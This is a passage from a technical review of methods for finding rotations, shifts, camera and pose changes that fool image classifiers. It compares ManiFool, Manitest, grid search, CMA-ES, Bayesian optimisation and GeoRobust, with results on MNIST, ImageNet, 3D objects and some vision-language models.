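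Comparing attacked accuracy with certified accuracy also checks the proof, since an attacked accuracy below the certified one would mean the certification contains a mistake. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses the comparison this way for pixel attacks.

A wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack may come from a loose certificate or a weak attack. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports such a gap for a different threat model, in which the attacker places a digital sticker over 2.4% of a traffic-sign photograph. Its two defended networks have certified accuracies of 53.5% and 60.0%, and accuracies of 80.9% and 85.7% under an actual patch attack, which leaves gaps of 27.4 and 25.7 points. The attack optimised its patches against the undefended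 networks, so patches designed to beat the defence might lower the accuracy under attack and narrow the gap.

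## How does ManiFool search for the smallest fooling transformation, and can its answer be trusted?

Engstrom and colleagues look for the worst transformation within fixed limits. ManiFool, a gradient-based search from 2017, has no such limits. It looks for the smallest geometric change that alters the predicted label and uses the size of that change to measure robustness. On a small MNIST network, the changes it finds are on average 1 to 9% larger than the smallest label-altering changes on a grid. Its developers didn't make this comparison on photographs, so their results don't show how far its ImageNet scores lie above the true minimum.

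### How large is a transformation?

A search for the smallest transformation needs a common measure for degrees and pixels. Fawzi and Frossard measure how much the picture changes along the way. The geodesic distance between two transformed versions of a picture is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the image manifold, the set of all transformed versions. If γ is a path that starts at the unmodified image (t = 0) and ends at the transformed one (t = 1), and I_γ(t) is the image at point t, the length of the path is

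$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\Big\|\frac{d}{dt}I_{\gamma(t)}\Big\|\,dt$$

A program can approximate this length by taking many small steps along the path and adding up the ℓ2 distances between successive images.

When a white stroke one pixel wide slides sideways over black, bilinear interpolation darkens one column as fast as it brightens the next, so each pixel of movement adds √2, or about 1.41, times the stroke's ℓ2 norm to the path length. After five pixels, the path length is 7.1 times the norm, but the ℓ2 distance between the first and last images is still 1.41 times the norm, as it was after one pixel.

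The invariance score of an image is the geodesic distance to the nearest transformation that changes the label, divided by the norm of the image:

$$\Delta(I)=\min_{\tau}\ \frac{d(e,\tau)}{\|I\|}\quad\text{with } k(I_\tau)\neq k(I)$$

Here τ is a transformation, e is the transformation that leaves the image unchanged, and k gives the predicted label. A classifier's score is the average over many images, and a higher score means a more robust classifier.

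Classifiers with similar accuracy can have different invariance scores. Fawzi and Frossard compared two MNIST classifiers, a convolutional network with 0.7% test error and a classifier built on fixed wavelet filters with 0.8%. Their invariance scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1, respectively. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network lowered the test error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the invariance score substantially.

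Engstrom and colleagues object that this measure is harder to interpret than limits in degrees and pixels. For example, if the stroke is three pixels wide, each pixel of movement adds only 0.82 to the score, so the same score corresponds to a shift 1.7 times as long.

An invariance score also can't be converted into robust accuracy. A round 0 changes little as it turns, so a 40° rotation may have a smaller geodesic distance than a two-pixel shift. If both fool the classifier, an evaluator who looks only at the smallest fooling transformation will see the rotation, which exceeds a 30° limit, and miss the shift, which is within a 3-pixel limit.

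### Manitest searches outwards on a grid

Fawzi and Frossard compute the score with a method they call Manitest. It lays a grid over the transformation parameters and works outwards from the unmodified image, much as Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route through a road network:

1. Set the distance of the unmodified image to zero and that of every other grid point to infinity.
2. Among the grid points that are not yet final, take the one with the smallest distance, make its distance final and run the classifier on its image.
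3. If the label has changed, stop. This distance, divided by the norm of the image, is the score.
4. Otherwise, update the distances of the neighbouring grid points and return to step 2.

The method differs from Dijkstra's algorithm in the update in step 4. Routes along the grid lines are too long for diagonal movements, so the program also considers routes that reach a neighbour from a point between two finished grid points. This technique is called fast marching. Because the program processes grid points in order of distance, the first one that changes the label is the nearest on the grid.

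That guarantee depends on accurate distances, but fast marching only approximates them. Its estimates are certain to converge to the true distance as the grid gets finer only if the image changes equally fast in every direction of the parameter space. Rotations and shifts don't satisfy this condition. Fawzi and Frossard report that the distances are accurate in practice if the grid is fine enough.

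The ManiFool paper's grid has steps of half a pixel, 9° of rotation and 0.1 in scale. Its rotation steps are much coarser than those in Engstrom and colleagues' grid, so it can miss ranges of fooling angles several degrees wide.

The computation Manitest needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations* (Kanbak, 2017), a master's thesis that contains the first version of ManiFool, gives an example with a target a few grid steps away. Manitest has to process at least 3 grid points before it reaches the target with one parameter, 9 with two and 27 with three. Each point also takes more computation as parameters are added, because it has more neighbours to update. Kanbak found Manitest too slow to run for affine transformations, which have six parameters.

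### ManiFool follows the gradient along the manifold

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with a gradient search. For one image it works like this:

1. Pick a target label other than the current one. Let f be the current label's score minus the target's, which is positive at the start.
2. Compute the gradient of f with respect to every pixel value, written ∇f.
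3. Compute the matrix J, which has a column for each transformation parameter. The column holds the rate at which each pixel value changes with that parameter.
4. Find the combination of parameter changes that best matches the direction −∇f:

$$u=-(J^{T}J)^{-1}J^{T}\nabla f$$

5. Rescale u to length 1, multiply it by a step size λ, and add a fixed share γ of the previous step.
6. Convert the result into a transformation and apply it.
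7. If the predicted label has changed, stop. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a maximum number of steps.
8. Repeat the search for other target labels and keep the result with the smallest geodesic distance.

Step 4 projects the pixel gradient onto the tangent space, which is the set of directions that stay on the manifold for a tiny movement. The gradient usually points to an image that no rotation or shift could produce, so the program replaces it with the closest direction in the tangent space. The matrix in front of ∇f is the pseudoinverse of J, which solves this least-squares problem. The method assumes that the tangent space exists. Wakin and colleagues showed that it doesn't for pictures with sharp edges and unlimited resolution, but with pixels and bilinear interpolation the program can still compute J.

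The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ distinguishes step 4 from ordinary gradient descent on the parameters. Suppose shifting the image by one pixel changes it by 4 units and lowers f by 2, while rotating it by one degree changes it by 1 unit and lowers f by 1. Suppose also that the two changes are at right angles in pixel space. Ordinary descent would move two pixels for every degree, but step 4 moves only an eighth of a pixel. It favors rotation because rotation lowers f twice as much for the same change in the image, which suits a search for the shortest path. The factor also makes the direction independent of whether the program measures angles in degrees or radians.

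ManiFool chooses its step size λ by line search. It tries a range of values, runs the classifier on each resulting image and keeps the one with the lowest f. Kanbak introduced this because long fixed steps sometimes raised f and short ones took too many iterations.

ImageNet has a thousand labels, so a separate search for each one would take too long. Kanbak and colleagues therefore target only the labels the network ranks as most probable after the current one. A search for one target also stops if it reaches a different wrong label, since any wrong label fools the network.

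### A single step for a rotation

If the attacker may only rotate the image, J has a single column. Call its entries rᵢ and the entries of the pixel gradient gᵢ. The projection becomes a fraction:

$$u=-\frac{\sum_i r_i\,g_i}{\sum_i r_i^2}$$

The numerator is the slope of f along the angle, the same chain-rule sum that the ordinary gradient attack uses. For a three-pixel image with r = (0.2, −0.1, 0.2) per degree and g = (−3, 1, 1), that sum is −0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = −0.5, the denominator is 0.09, and u is 5.6. Rescaling turns 5.6 into 1. With a single parameter, only the projection's sign remains, so the program rotates in the positive direction.

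Suppose f starts at 2 with a slope of −0.5 per degree. At that rate, it would reach zero at 4°. The line search tries 1°, 2°, 4° and 8° and finds f values of 1.6, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.9. It picks 4°, where f is lowest but still positive, so the label hasn't changed and the search continues from there.

To turn the step into a transformation, the program uses the matrix exponential. For a rotation by θ, in radians, this gives exactly the rotation matrix:

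$$\exp\begin{pmatrix}0&-\theta\\ \theta&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

The exponential is an infinite series whose first two terms are the identity matrix and the matrix in the brackets. If the program stopped after those two terms, every pixel would move along a straight line instead of an arc, and a 4° step would enlarge the picture by about 0.24%. The full series keeps the result a pure rotation. With shifts included, the matrices have a third row and column, and the exponential works the same way.

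In the example, f rises again between 4° and 8°. If f stays above zero throughout this dip, a search without momentum settles at the bottom and fails. With γ = 0.5, the next step includes half of the previous one, or 2°, which may carry the search past the bottom and out of the dip. Kanbak and colleagues added momentum because they found it made the search more accurate and less likely to end in a local minimum.

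Repeated steps can also blur the image. Shifting the one-pixel stroke by half a pixel twice spreads it over three columns with brightness 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, while a single one-pixel shift leaves it sharp. A classifier might fail only on the blurred version, which would make the score too low. Kanbak recommends combining the steps and applying the total transformation to the original image.

### The test against Manitest

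Kanbak and colleagues ran both methods on 1,000 MNIST images, using a network with two convolutional layers. They limited ManiFool to 50 steps per target. The times are averages per image, measured on a server without a graphics processor.

| Allowed changes | ManiFool score | Manitest score | Excess | ManiFool time | Manitest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts (2 parameters) | 1.68 | 1.54 | 9.1% | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
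| Rotation and shifts (3) | 1.40 | 1.33 | 5.3% | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Scaling and shifts (3) | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.8% | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| Rotation, scaling and shifts (4) | 1.26 | 1.25 | 0.8% | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

ManiFool is barely faster than Manitest with two parameters, but it takes about 85% less time with rotation and shifts. Manitest's running time hardly changes between three parameters and four, even though it should grow exponentially with the number of parameters. This is probably because the nearest fooling transformation is closer when more kinds of change are available, so Manitest stops earlier.

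The excess is an average, so errors on individual images can be larger. Kanbak found that ManiFool sometimes beat Manitest, generally because the best transformation lay between grid points. These cases lower the average and partly offset the images on which ManiFool did worse. The excess is also measured against the smallest transformation on the grid. The true minimum may be smaller, so ManiFool's excess over it may be larger than the table shows.

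Both columns of scores use the same approximation for the distance. Finding the shortest path takes a lot of computation, so Kanbak and colleagues assume that the direct route is the shortest, cut it into small steps and add up the ℓ2 distances. They tested this approximation on 200 MNIST images with three random shifts each. The result was on average 0.11 below the fast marching distance, which averaged 2.52, and the two had a correlation of 0.9988. This is accurate enough to compare one shift with another, but the test didn't include rotations, for which the direct route may be further from the shortest.

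### How often did the first version fail?

The version of ManiFool in Kanbak's thesis did much worse. It had a line search but no momentum, and it chose the target label again at every step. On 1,000 MNIST images, it found a fooling shift for only 60.7%. It succeeded on 96% with rotation and scaling added, 99.1% with affine transformations, and 99.2% with projective transformations, which have eight parameters.

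The search probably causes the failures, since a large enough shift pushes most of a digit out of the frame. Fawzi and Frossard report that Manitest found a fooling transformation in all of their experiments, including shifts on MNIST. Kanbak blames local minima of the score difference and a tendency to oscillate. When two target labels favor opposite steps, the search can switch between them at every step and make no progress. The later version avoids this by keeping one target for a whole run.

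These success rates are consistent with the idea that gradient searches get stuck more easily when they have few parameters, but they don't prove it. Affine transformations include every shift, along with many other ways to fool the classifier, so part of the rise from 60.7% to 99.1% would occur even if the search got stuck equally often.

Kanbak recorded scores only for the images on which ManiFool succeeded. On those images, ManiFool scored 1.633 for shifts, 19% above Manitest's 1.377. With rotation and scaling added, it scored 1.536, 25% above Manitest's 1.228. The later version of ManiFool scores 9% and 1% above Manitest. Its searches also take roughly eight to fourteen times as long as the earlier version's, if the hardware was comparable, which seems likely because Manitest's times barely changed. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from a more thorough search.

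The main text of the later paper gives no success rate. The average score covers only successes, so if the later version still failed on some images, the score leaves out the ones that were hardest for the search.

### Scores on ImageNet

Kanbak and colleagues then scored seven ImageNet networks on 5,000 random validation images, without checking the results against Manitest. The networks were AlexNet, three ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, and three networks of an older design, VGG, with 11, 13 and 16 layers. Within each family, deeper networks scored higher, both for affine transformations and for the four-parameter combination of rotation, scaling and shifts. Depth alone doesn't explain the scores, since ResNet-18 scored lower than the shallower VGG-16. The number of weights alone doesn't explain them either, since VGG-16 has more weights than ResNet-50 but scored lower.

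If ManiFool overstates the minimum by about the same amount for every network, the networks' robustness ranking doesn't change. But rougher landscapes in some networks could distort the ranking, because the search would get stuck more often on those networks and return larger transformations or none. Those networks would then look more robust than they are.

Kanbak and colleagues also measured robustness without using the gradient. They applied ten random transformations of a given geodesic distance to each image and counted how often the label changed. Deeper networks were more robust to these too, so the effect of depth is unlikely to come only from failed searches. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better than the VGG networks on random transformations, but the ranking for the smallest fooling transformations was somewhat different. The difference may be real, because a network can be robust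 to typical transformations and still fail on a few small ones. It may also reflect errors in the search, and we would need a better search to find out.

The averages also pass a simple consistency check. Allowing more kinds of transformation can never raise the true minimum, because the old transformations remain available. In Kanbak's earlier test of the three ResNets on 1,000 ImageNet images, the average scores fell as the set grew from similarity to affine to projective transformations. But a search whose results were 30% too high for every set would also pass this check.

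### Fine-tuning on the transformed images

Kanbak and colleagues also used ManiFool to make a network more robust. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, found a fooling affine transformation for each training image, and continued training on the transformed images at half the learning rate. For comparison, they also continued training on randomly transformed images and on unmodified ones. The random transformations had the same geodesic distance as the median ManiFool result, so the two kinds of transformation were similar in size.

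| Network | Invariance score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.13 |
| After one epoch on unmodified images | 1.10 |
| After one epoch on random transformations | 1.55 |
| After one epoch on ManiFool's transformations | 1.78 |

Random transformations produced about two thirds of the gain (0.42 of 0.65 points), so choosing the transformations with ManiFool accounts for the remaining third. The training also reduced accuracy on unmodified images by 0.6%.

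All four scores come from ManiFool. Training a network on the output of one search may make it resistant to that search in particular, for example by creating a local minimum where the search gets stuck. The score would then rise even though a fooling transformation remained nearby. A test with random affine transformations suggests that at least part of the gain is real. At a geodesic distance of 2.5, fine-tuning lowered the rate of label changes by more than 20%. But random transformations are weak evidence about the worst case, so the size of the worst-case gain is uncertain.

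Engstrom and colleagues consider this fine-tuning less effective than their own method, which trains on the worst of ten random transformations. They attribute the difference to the obstacles first-order methods face. The two groups used different transformations and measures of robustness, so their results can't be compared directly.

### Is the distance close to the minimum?

Engstrom and colleagues' main criticism is that the loss has many local maxima, so it is unclear how close ManiFool's search comes to the result of exhaustive enumeration. They didn't run ManiFool, but inferred this from their experiments with a different gradient attack.

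On MNIST, the comparison with Manitest largely resolves the criticism. With rotation and shifts, ManiFool's average is within about 5% of the grid minimum. The plain gradient attack did much worse on MNIST, missing most of the errors that grid search found. The networks and measures differed, but the contrast is large enough to need an explanation.

Part of the explanation is that ManiFool has an easier task. A search for the worst transformation within wide limits may have to cross the whole range to find the highest loss. The smallest fooling transformation is by definition the one nearest the unmodified image, so a search that starts there has less distance to cover and less room to run into local maxima.

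ManiFool has several improvements that Engstrom and colleagues' attack lacked. It uses a line search and momentum, stops at the first image that fools the classifier, and makes more than one attempt by searching for several target labels. It also uses the difference between two label scores, which can keep changing where the cross-entropy is almost flat. This probably helps on MNIST, where flat regions were the main obstacle.

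The obstacle on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was different because the loss had many low peaks, so the good result on MNIST doesn't show how well ManiFool performs there. Starting from the unmodified image can also be a disadvantage. Suppose a classifier errs on rotations beyond 20° clockwise and beyond 6° anticlockwise. Suppose also that f falls steadily clockwise, but rises over the first 2° anticlockwise before it drops. ManiFool follows the slope clockwise and returns a rotation more than three times as large as the smallest that fools the classifier. Repeating the search for the same target gives the same answer because it always starts at the same point. A search for another target may start anticlockwise, but it isn't guaranteed to.

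A grid search would be a feasible way to check ManiFool's results directly on photographs. Engstrom and colleagues' grid of rotations and shifts has 775 points, and combining each with five sizes would give 3,875. If any of these transformations fools the classifier at a smaller geodesic distance than ManiFool's result, that result is too large. The random transformations that Kanbak and colleagues already applied to 5,000 ImageNet images could provide a weaker check, but they don't report in the main text how often one of these fooled the classifier at a smaller distance than ManiFool's result for the same image.

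### Later use

ManiFool's best-documented later use is generating training images. In *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*, Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019) moved medical images towards the point where a classifier changes its label, stepped back just before it and added the results to the training set. On unmodified test photographs of skin lesions, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 78.6% using ordinary random augmentation. Under randomly chosen affine transformations, accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 69.6%.

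The ordinary augmentation consisted of rotations and horizontal flips, while ManiFool's transformations also included shifts, scaling and shear. Some of the 9-point gain on affine transformations may therefore come from training on more kinds of transformation rather than from ManiFool's search. Paschali and colleagues tested robustness only with random transformations, not an exhaustive search, so their results don't show how close ManiFool comes to finding the smallest fooling transformation.

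A limited literature search found no later comparison of ManiFool with an exhaustive search on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, though one may exist. C4DT's software catalogue entry *ManiFool* (2019) lists the code as inactive. ManiFool's scores on photographs are best read as upper bounds on the smallest fooling distance, subject to a small measurement error.

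## What replaces a grid when there are more than three parameters?

With ten values per parameter, a grid has 1,000 points for three parameters and a million for the six of an affine transformation. On one graphics card, a grid search over the whole ImageNet validation set takes two weeks with four parameters and almost five months with five. When a grid would take too long, evaluators use searches that need only the classifier's outputs and choose each new point based on the results so far. One such search, GeoRobust, needed about 1,300 evaluations per image to match a grid of 100,000 points over four parameters. Gradient methods can also work, as in a search over the poses of 3D objects where one beat random search, though it used far more computation.

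### What a larger grid costs

Wang and colleagues timed a grid of 100,000 points on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images. On an RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020, the grid took 251.3 seconds per image, or about 2.5 milliseconds per forward pass. The table uses that rate to estimate how long grids with ten values per parameter would take on a sample of 500 images and on all 50,000 validation images.

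| Parameters | Grid points | One image | 500 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.5 seconds | 21 minutes | 35 hours |
| 4 | 10,000 | 25 seconds | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
| 5 | 100,000 | 4 minutes | 35 hours | 145 days |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 14 days | 4 years |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 289 days | 396 years | 39,600 years |

A GPU ten times as fast allows only one more parameter in the same time. Using fewer values per parameter saves more time, but the grid soon becomes too coarse. With five values each, six parameters need 15,625 points, and rotations of up to 30° in either direction are tested only every 15°.

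Random sampling has the same problem. Suppose the classifier fails in a box that covers a fifth of every parameter's range. With three parameters, a grid with six values per parameter has 216 points and always finds the box, while random sampling needs 373 tries to find it with 95% probability. With six parameters, the grid needs 46,656 points and random sampling needs about 46,800 tries.

To do better than random sampling, a search has to use the results from points it has already tried. The methods below all assume that neighbouring points tend to give similar results, so that the correct label's lead is already shrinking somewhere near a failure. If a failure is surrounded by confident correct predictions, these methods are no more likely to find it than random sampling is.

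### Searching around the best points so far

Random search with local refinement starts with draws from the whole range, then concentrates on the part that gave the best results. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used a version of this in *Strike (with) a Pose* to choose the pose of a 3D object. Because they had noticed that the object's distance from the camera strongly affected the prediction, their program tries ten random poses at each of 30 distances, then makes further draws between the two best distances.

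Evolutionary search keeps a group of good candidates. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019) uses a genetic algorithm in which each candidate is a short sequence of image changes. The algorithm makes new candidates by combining parts of two old ones or altering one at random.

For continuous parameters, the usual choice is CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud and gradually moves and reshapes it. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, used it to rotate, move and resize an object from a photograph, with six parameters in all:

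1. Draw a batch of candidates from the cloud and generate an image for each.
2. Keep the ten images with the highest loss, and from those the five that look most natural.
3. Move the centre of the cloud to the average of those five.
4. Stretch the cloud in the directions that led to good candidates, and return to step 1.

If large rotations fool the model only in combination with large shifts, the cloud of candidates becomes long and narrow along the diagonal where both increase together. The method uses only the ranking of the candidates by loss, so a sudden jump in the loss doesn't disrupt it as it would a gradient method. It still can't make progress in a large flat region, because the candidates there all have the same loss and can't be ranked.

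### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the losses measured so far. The usual model, a Gaussian process, predicts the loss at every untried point and gives an uncertainty that grows with the distance from points already tried. An acquisition function then chooses the next point. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) uses expected improvement, which for a search that maximises the loss is

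$$\mathrm{EI}(\kappa)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \mathcal{L}(\kappa)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}})\big]$$

where κ stands for the transformation parameters and 𝓛_best is the highest loss so far. Suppose that is 2.0. One candidate has a predicted loss of 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a predicted loss of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The expected improvements are 0.008 and 0.198, so the search tries the second candidate, although its predicted loss is lower.

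Bayesian optimization suits problems with few dimensions and resource-intensive queries, according to *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020). *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that it quickly becomes ineffective as dimensions are added. Choosing the next point also takes time, because a standard Gaussian process solves a system with one equation per past trial. Ten times as many trials mean about a thousand times as much work for each fit. When a forward pass takes 2.5 milliseconds, choosing a point this way can take longer than testing it.

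Bayesian optimisation makes more sense when each test is slow. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) uses it to adjust a spotlight's settings so that a robot fails its task. Each trial requires a full run of the robot or its simulation, and the attacker has no access to gradients.

### Dividing the parameter box

GeoRobust is based on DIRECT, an algorithm from 1993 that cuts the parameter range into smaller and smaller boxes. It tries to minimise the margin, the correct label's score minus the highest other score. For rotations of up to 20° and two shifts, it works like this:

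1. Rescale the three ranges to a cube with sides of length 1. The centre is the unmodified image.
2. Try two points along each parameter, a third of the range to either side of the centre. For the rotation, these are −13.3° and 13.3°.
3. Cut the cube into thirds so that each tried point becomes the centre of its own box, and give the best results the largest boxes.
4. Select the boxes that could contain the lowest margin, and divide them in the same way.
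5. When the budget runs out, return the point with the lowest margin.

Step 4 uses the idea of a Lipschitz constant without needing its value. If the margin changes at a rate of at most K, then a box with half-width σ and a margin of ℓ(c) at its centre can't contain a margin below ℓ(c) − Kσ. DIRECT selects box p if some positive K exists for which

$$\ell(c_p)-K\sigma_p\ \le\ \ell(c_q)-K\sigma_q\quad\text{for every other box } q$$

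and the possible improvement isn't negligible. Suppose box A has a half-width of 1/6 and a margin of 0.9, while the smaller boxes B and C have half-widths of 1/18 and margins of 0.4 and 0.6. A is the most promising if K is above 4.5, and B if K is below 4.5. No value of K favours C. The algorithm therefore divides A, which it has hardly explored, and B, where the result is already good. GeoRobust relaxes this rule and also divides some boxes like C, because the extra points fit into the same batch on the graphics card.

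DIRECT always divides at least one of the largest remaining boxes, so it eventually searches every part of the range. For n parameters, Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds the result is within K(T + 1)^(−1/n) of the true minimum. Halving this guaranteed error takes about 8 times as many rounds with three parameters and 64 times as many with six. The worst-case computation therefore still grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as it does for a grid. *Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation* (2026) also notes that DIRECT can't guarantee the best solution without a finite K.

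GeoRobust also reports a "verified" accuracy, based on a lower bound for the margin that it calculates from the steepest slope between points it has tried. One Swin transformer had 34.6% accuracy under attack and 13.2% verified accuracy. The second figure is an unproven estimate, because the margin may change faster somewhere the search hasn't covered. Batten and colleagues use a computed limit on the slope to divide the parameter range, but they apply it to pixel values, for which such limits are much easier to obtain.

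### GeoRobust against grids and random sampling

Wang and colleagues compared the three searches on a ResNet-50 that classified 74% of the unmodified images correctly. They allowed rotations up to 20°, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and 10% changes in size. The table gives the percentage accuracy left after each search, with the number of evaluations per image in brackets.

| Allowed changes | GeoRobust | Random sampling | Grid |
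|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (1 parameter) | 58 (667) | 58 (2,000) | 58 (2,000) |
| Shifts (2) | 57 (1,046) | 57 (4,000) | 59 (5,000) |
| Rotation and scaling (2) | 54 (1,096) | 56 (4,000) | 56 (5,000) |
| Scaling and shifts (3) | 57 (1,170) | 60 (6,000) | 57 (10,000) |
| Rotation and shifts (3) | 46 (1,187) | 51 (6,000) | 49 (10,000) |
| Rotation, scaling and shifts (4) | 46 (1,295) | 49 (8,000) | 46 (100,000) |

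GeoRobust is at least as strong as the other searches in every comparison. With four parameters, it takes 4.5 seconds per image, compared with 251.3 for the grid. With rotation and shifts, it finds failures that a grid of 10,000 points misses. Random sampling does worse only when more than one parameter varies.

The accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images, so a three-point difference may be only three images. The saving in computation is much better established than the difference in accuracy. The test also covers at most four parameters and leaves out Bayesian, evolutionary and gradient searches. Theau and Ducoffe's runway experiment partly addresses these limits by comparing GeoRobust with an adaptive gradient attack, which GeoRobust beat.

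*Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (2019) compared Bayesian optimisation with a search trained by reinforcement learning, using twelve parameters that set the lighting and viewpoint of a rendered object. The reinforcement learning search seemed to find worse cases than Bayesian optimisation after the same number of iterations.

### Turning and moving a 3D object

Alcorn and colleagues tested whether gradients work on another problem with few parameters. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a fire truck, and varied three rotation angles and three position coordinates. The object could turn all the way round in any direction, while the camera, lighting and background stayed fixed.

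With such a wide range of poses, finding an error takes almost no searching. For the median object, Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, recognised only 3.09% of random poses. Alcorn and colleagues therefore tried the harder task of making the classifier predict a particular wrong label. They chose 50 target labels per object and ran the search 50 times per target. Each run started from the best of 300 random poses and continued for 100 iterations.

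| Search | Median success rate | Median highest probability of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Gradient from finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradient from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The finite-difference method estimates each slope by rendering the object twice with slightly different parameter values. It clearly beat random search, although Alcorn and colleagues describe the landscape as highly non-convex. This is the best evidence that gradients can help even when there are few parameters.

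However, the comparison gave each method the same number of iterations rather than the same amount of computation. The program represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so it optimises nine numbers and needs 18 renders per gradient step. A run of 100 steps takes 1,800 renders, compared with 100 for random search. If every random pose had the same chance of producing the target label, random search with 1,800 renders would succeed more than 99% of the time. That assumption is optimistic, and Alcorn and colleagues didn't run this test, but the gradient's advantage could well disappear if both methods used the same number of renders.

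The differentiable renderer did much worse. It computes the gradient by backpropagation, which requires replacing a step that has no useful gradient with an approximation, and Alcorn and colleagues found the resulting gradient surprisingly noisy. They caution that this row isn't directly comparable with the other two, because the renderers and lighting differ. Still, it suggests that a gradient search can fail because the gradient is poor, even where a better estimate would help.

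The random starts probably contributed to the success of the finite-difference method too. The best of 300 poses is likely to be on the slope of a fairly high peak, so the gradient steps only need to reach the top. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* similarly uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the starting transformation and a gradient method to refine it.

### Cameras, lights and colours

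Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, moved the camera instead of the object. The camera has ten parameters, so a grid with ten values for each would take most of a year per image at the rate above. They used CMA-ES, starting from images that the classifier labelled correctly. It found a nearby failure for 71% of images on a ResNet-18, with an average change of 1.83% in the camera parameters. The share was 45% for an anti-aliased network and 85% for a vision transformer.

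Madan and colleagues trained the networks on about half a million images with the same range of cameras and lights, so unusual viewpoints don't explain these failures. Their results compare classifiers under one search method, so they don't show whether CMA-ES was better than random sampling.

Madan and colleagues also discuss a simpler task, in which a network separates two box-shaped clouds of points. They report that projected gradient descent had found failures there only above about 60 dimensions, while CMA-ES found them in 20. That fits the argument that gradients need many parameters. But their plots for this task show a single clean boundary between right and wrong answers rather than scattered errors, so a rugged landscape may not be why gradient descent failed. A flat loss is another possible reason, which the plots don't test.

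The loss landscape seems to be more complicated for viewpoints of realistic objects. ViewFool, an earlier attack, learns a distribution of camera positions that fool a classifier. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) uses a mixture of several Gaussians instead, and the resulting distribution has more peaks. This suggests that a single object can have several separate regions of viewpoints that fool the classifier, and a search that follows one path could easily miss some of them.

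Colour attacks can have as few as two parameters. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) shifts the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation by another, which leaves the shapes in the picture intact. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) uses gradient descent to search over hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (2023) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search over combinations of the same five changes.

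Gradients should work better for colour than for rotation. Changing the hue doesn't move any pixels, and each colour channel of a pixel changes at a constant rate over long stretches of the colour wheel, so the slope at the starting point stays accurate over a larger change. This is an inference from the formula, supported by the strong gradient attack on brightness and contrast in *TSS*. With only hue and saturation, an evaluator hardly needs a gradient, since 36 hues and 20 saturations make a grid of 720 points.

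### Vision-language models

Ruan and colleagues applied their evolutionary search to models that match pictures with text or answer questions about pictures, using 300 images per dataset. The search takes about 17 minutes per image for 15 rounds on an RTX 3090 because generative models have to draw every new view. The researchers avoided gradients because the gradients would have had to pass through all the generative steps.

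The first two rows of the table give classification accuracy, and the last two give accuracy on questions about images. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Unmodified | Average of 10 random poses | Average of 10 poses from the final cloud | Pose at the cloud's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.0 | 62.6 | 54.0 | 18.0 |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 81.0 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 15.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 68.6 | 56.3 | 54.3 | 53.8 |
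| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 56.3 | 50.7 | 50.3 |

The random baseline of 62.6% on OpenCLIP is an average over ten poses, not the worst of ten, so the drop to 18.0% may overstate the evolutionary search's advantage over random search. On Engstrom and colleagues' standard networks, accuracy under the worst of ten random transformations was 41 percentage points lower than under a single one for CIFAR-10, but only 16 points lower for ImageNet. The worst of ten random poses might therefore lower OpenCLIP's accuracy almost as much as the evolutionary search does, or much less.

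For the question-answering models, the search gains only a few points over an average random pose. It optimised the poses against LLaVA's image encoder and, for GPT-4o, against a separate CLIP model, rather than against the full models, so the figures understate what a direct search could find. LLaVA and GPT-4o are also well behind the models of 2026.

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the generated images rather than the poses. Ruan and colleagues reproduced the poses of 12 real objects in front of a camera. OpenCLIP misclassified every generated image but recognised 51.3% of the video frames.

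Recent work on robots points to similar weaknesses but does not settle which search is best. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which camera changes reduced the success rate of vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and instructions, from over 90% to below 30%. Those tests used preset changes and did not search for the worst camera position. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a grid, a gradient attack and a gradient-free search on a current vision-language model over the same geometric parameters.

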